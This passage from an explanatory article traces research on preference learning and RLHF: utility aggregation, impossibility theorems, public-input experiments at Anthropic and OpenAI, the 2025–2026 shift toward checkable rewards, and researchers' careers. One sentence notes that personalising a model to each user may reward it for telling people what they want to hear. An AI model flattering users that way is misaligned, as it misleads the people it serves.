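| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Adding the utilities favours A, which is nearly useless to the second person, while multiplying them favours B, because a very low utility for anyone lowers the product sharply. Multiplying protects minorities better, but it requires data on how much each person gains, which a single comparison does not provide.

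The Stanford course teaches two impossibility theorems about rules for combining people's preferences. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, under any voting rule with three or more possible winners, someone can sometimes gain by voting insincerely, unless the rule uses chance or one person decides everything.

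Companies have also tried public participation. In an Anthropic experiment, members of the public helped write the principles for a language model, and OpenAI funded ten teams to explore democratic input. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* regards both as evidence that participation can work in practice, but warns that one person could pose as many participants. Adapting a model to each user avoids the need for a collective decision, but may reward the model for telling people what they want to hear.

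### The subject in 2025 and 2026

Research has since shifted from RLHF towards training on answers that a program can check. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which tracks research topics month by month, found RLHF in about a quarter of reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024. By early 2025, GRPO had reached about 65 per cent, and training with checkable rewards was also rising. GRPO is an algorithm that can also use a reward model trained on human judgements, so the comparison is imperfect. A smaller share need not mean fewer RLHF papers, since the total may have grown.

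The Google Scholar data stop in the month when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a prominent model trained with checkable rewards, so the high figure does not contradict this shift. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025.

RLHF is now taught as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes one chapter to it and the next to reasoning models trained with checkable rewards. But Lambert still considers preference data hard to replace.

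The subject has spread to fields where the Bradley–Terry model was already familiar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites two papers from that year in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and one in *Operations Research*. One deals with people whose preferences differ, and another with choosing which comparisons to collect. Journals publish slowly, so some of this work probably began when RLHF was at its most fashionable.

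### Careers and recognition

The clearest benefit for researchers who had worked on preferences before ChatGPT was a larger audience. Joachims and Yue received invitations to explain much older ideas to people interested in chatbots. The survey by Kaufmann, Hüllermeier and colleagues appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 with the journal's Survey Certification, a mark of distinction. Julia Kreutzer, who had studied ratings of translations at Heidelberg, co-wrote a 2024 paper on aligning language models with both global and local preferences.

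Some also moved to new posts. Bıyık went from Stanford to the University of Southern California by 2023, and returned as a guest lecturer for the 2026 preferences course. His move may not have depended on RLHF, because universities were already hiring in robotics and machine learning, and his research would have qualified him for either. Yue was already a professor at Caltech, with awards in fields including robotics and sports analytics, so his standing did not depend on RLHF.
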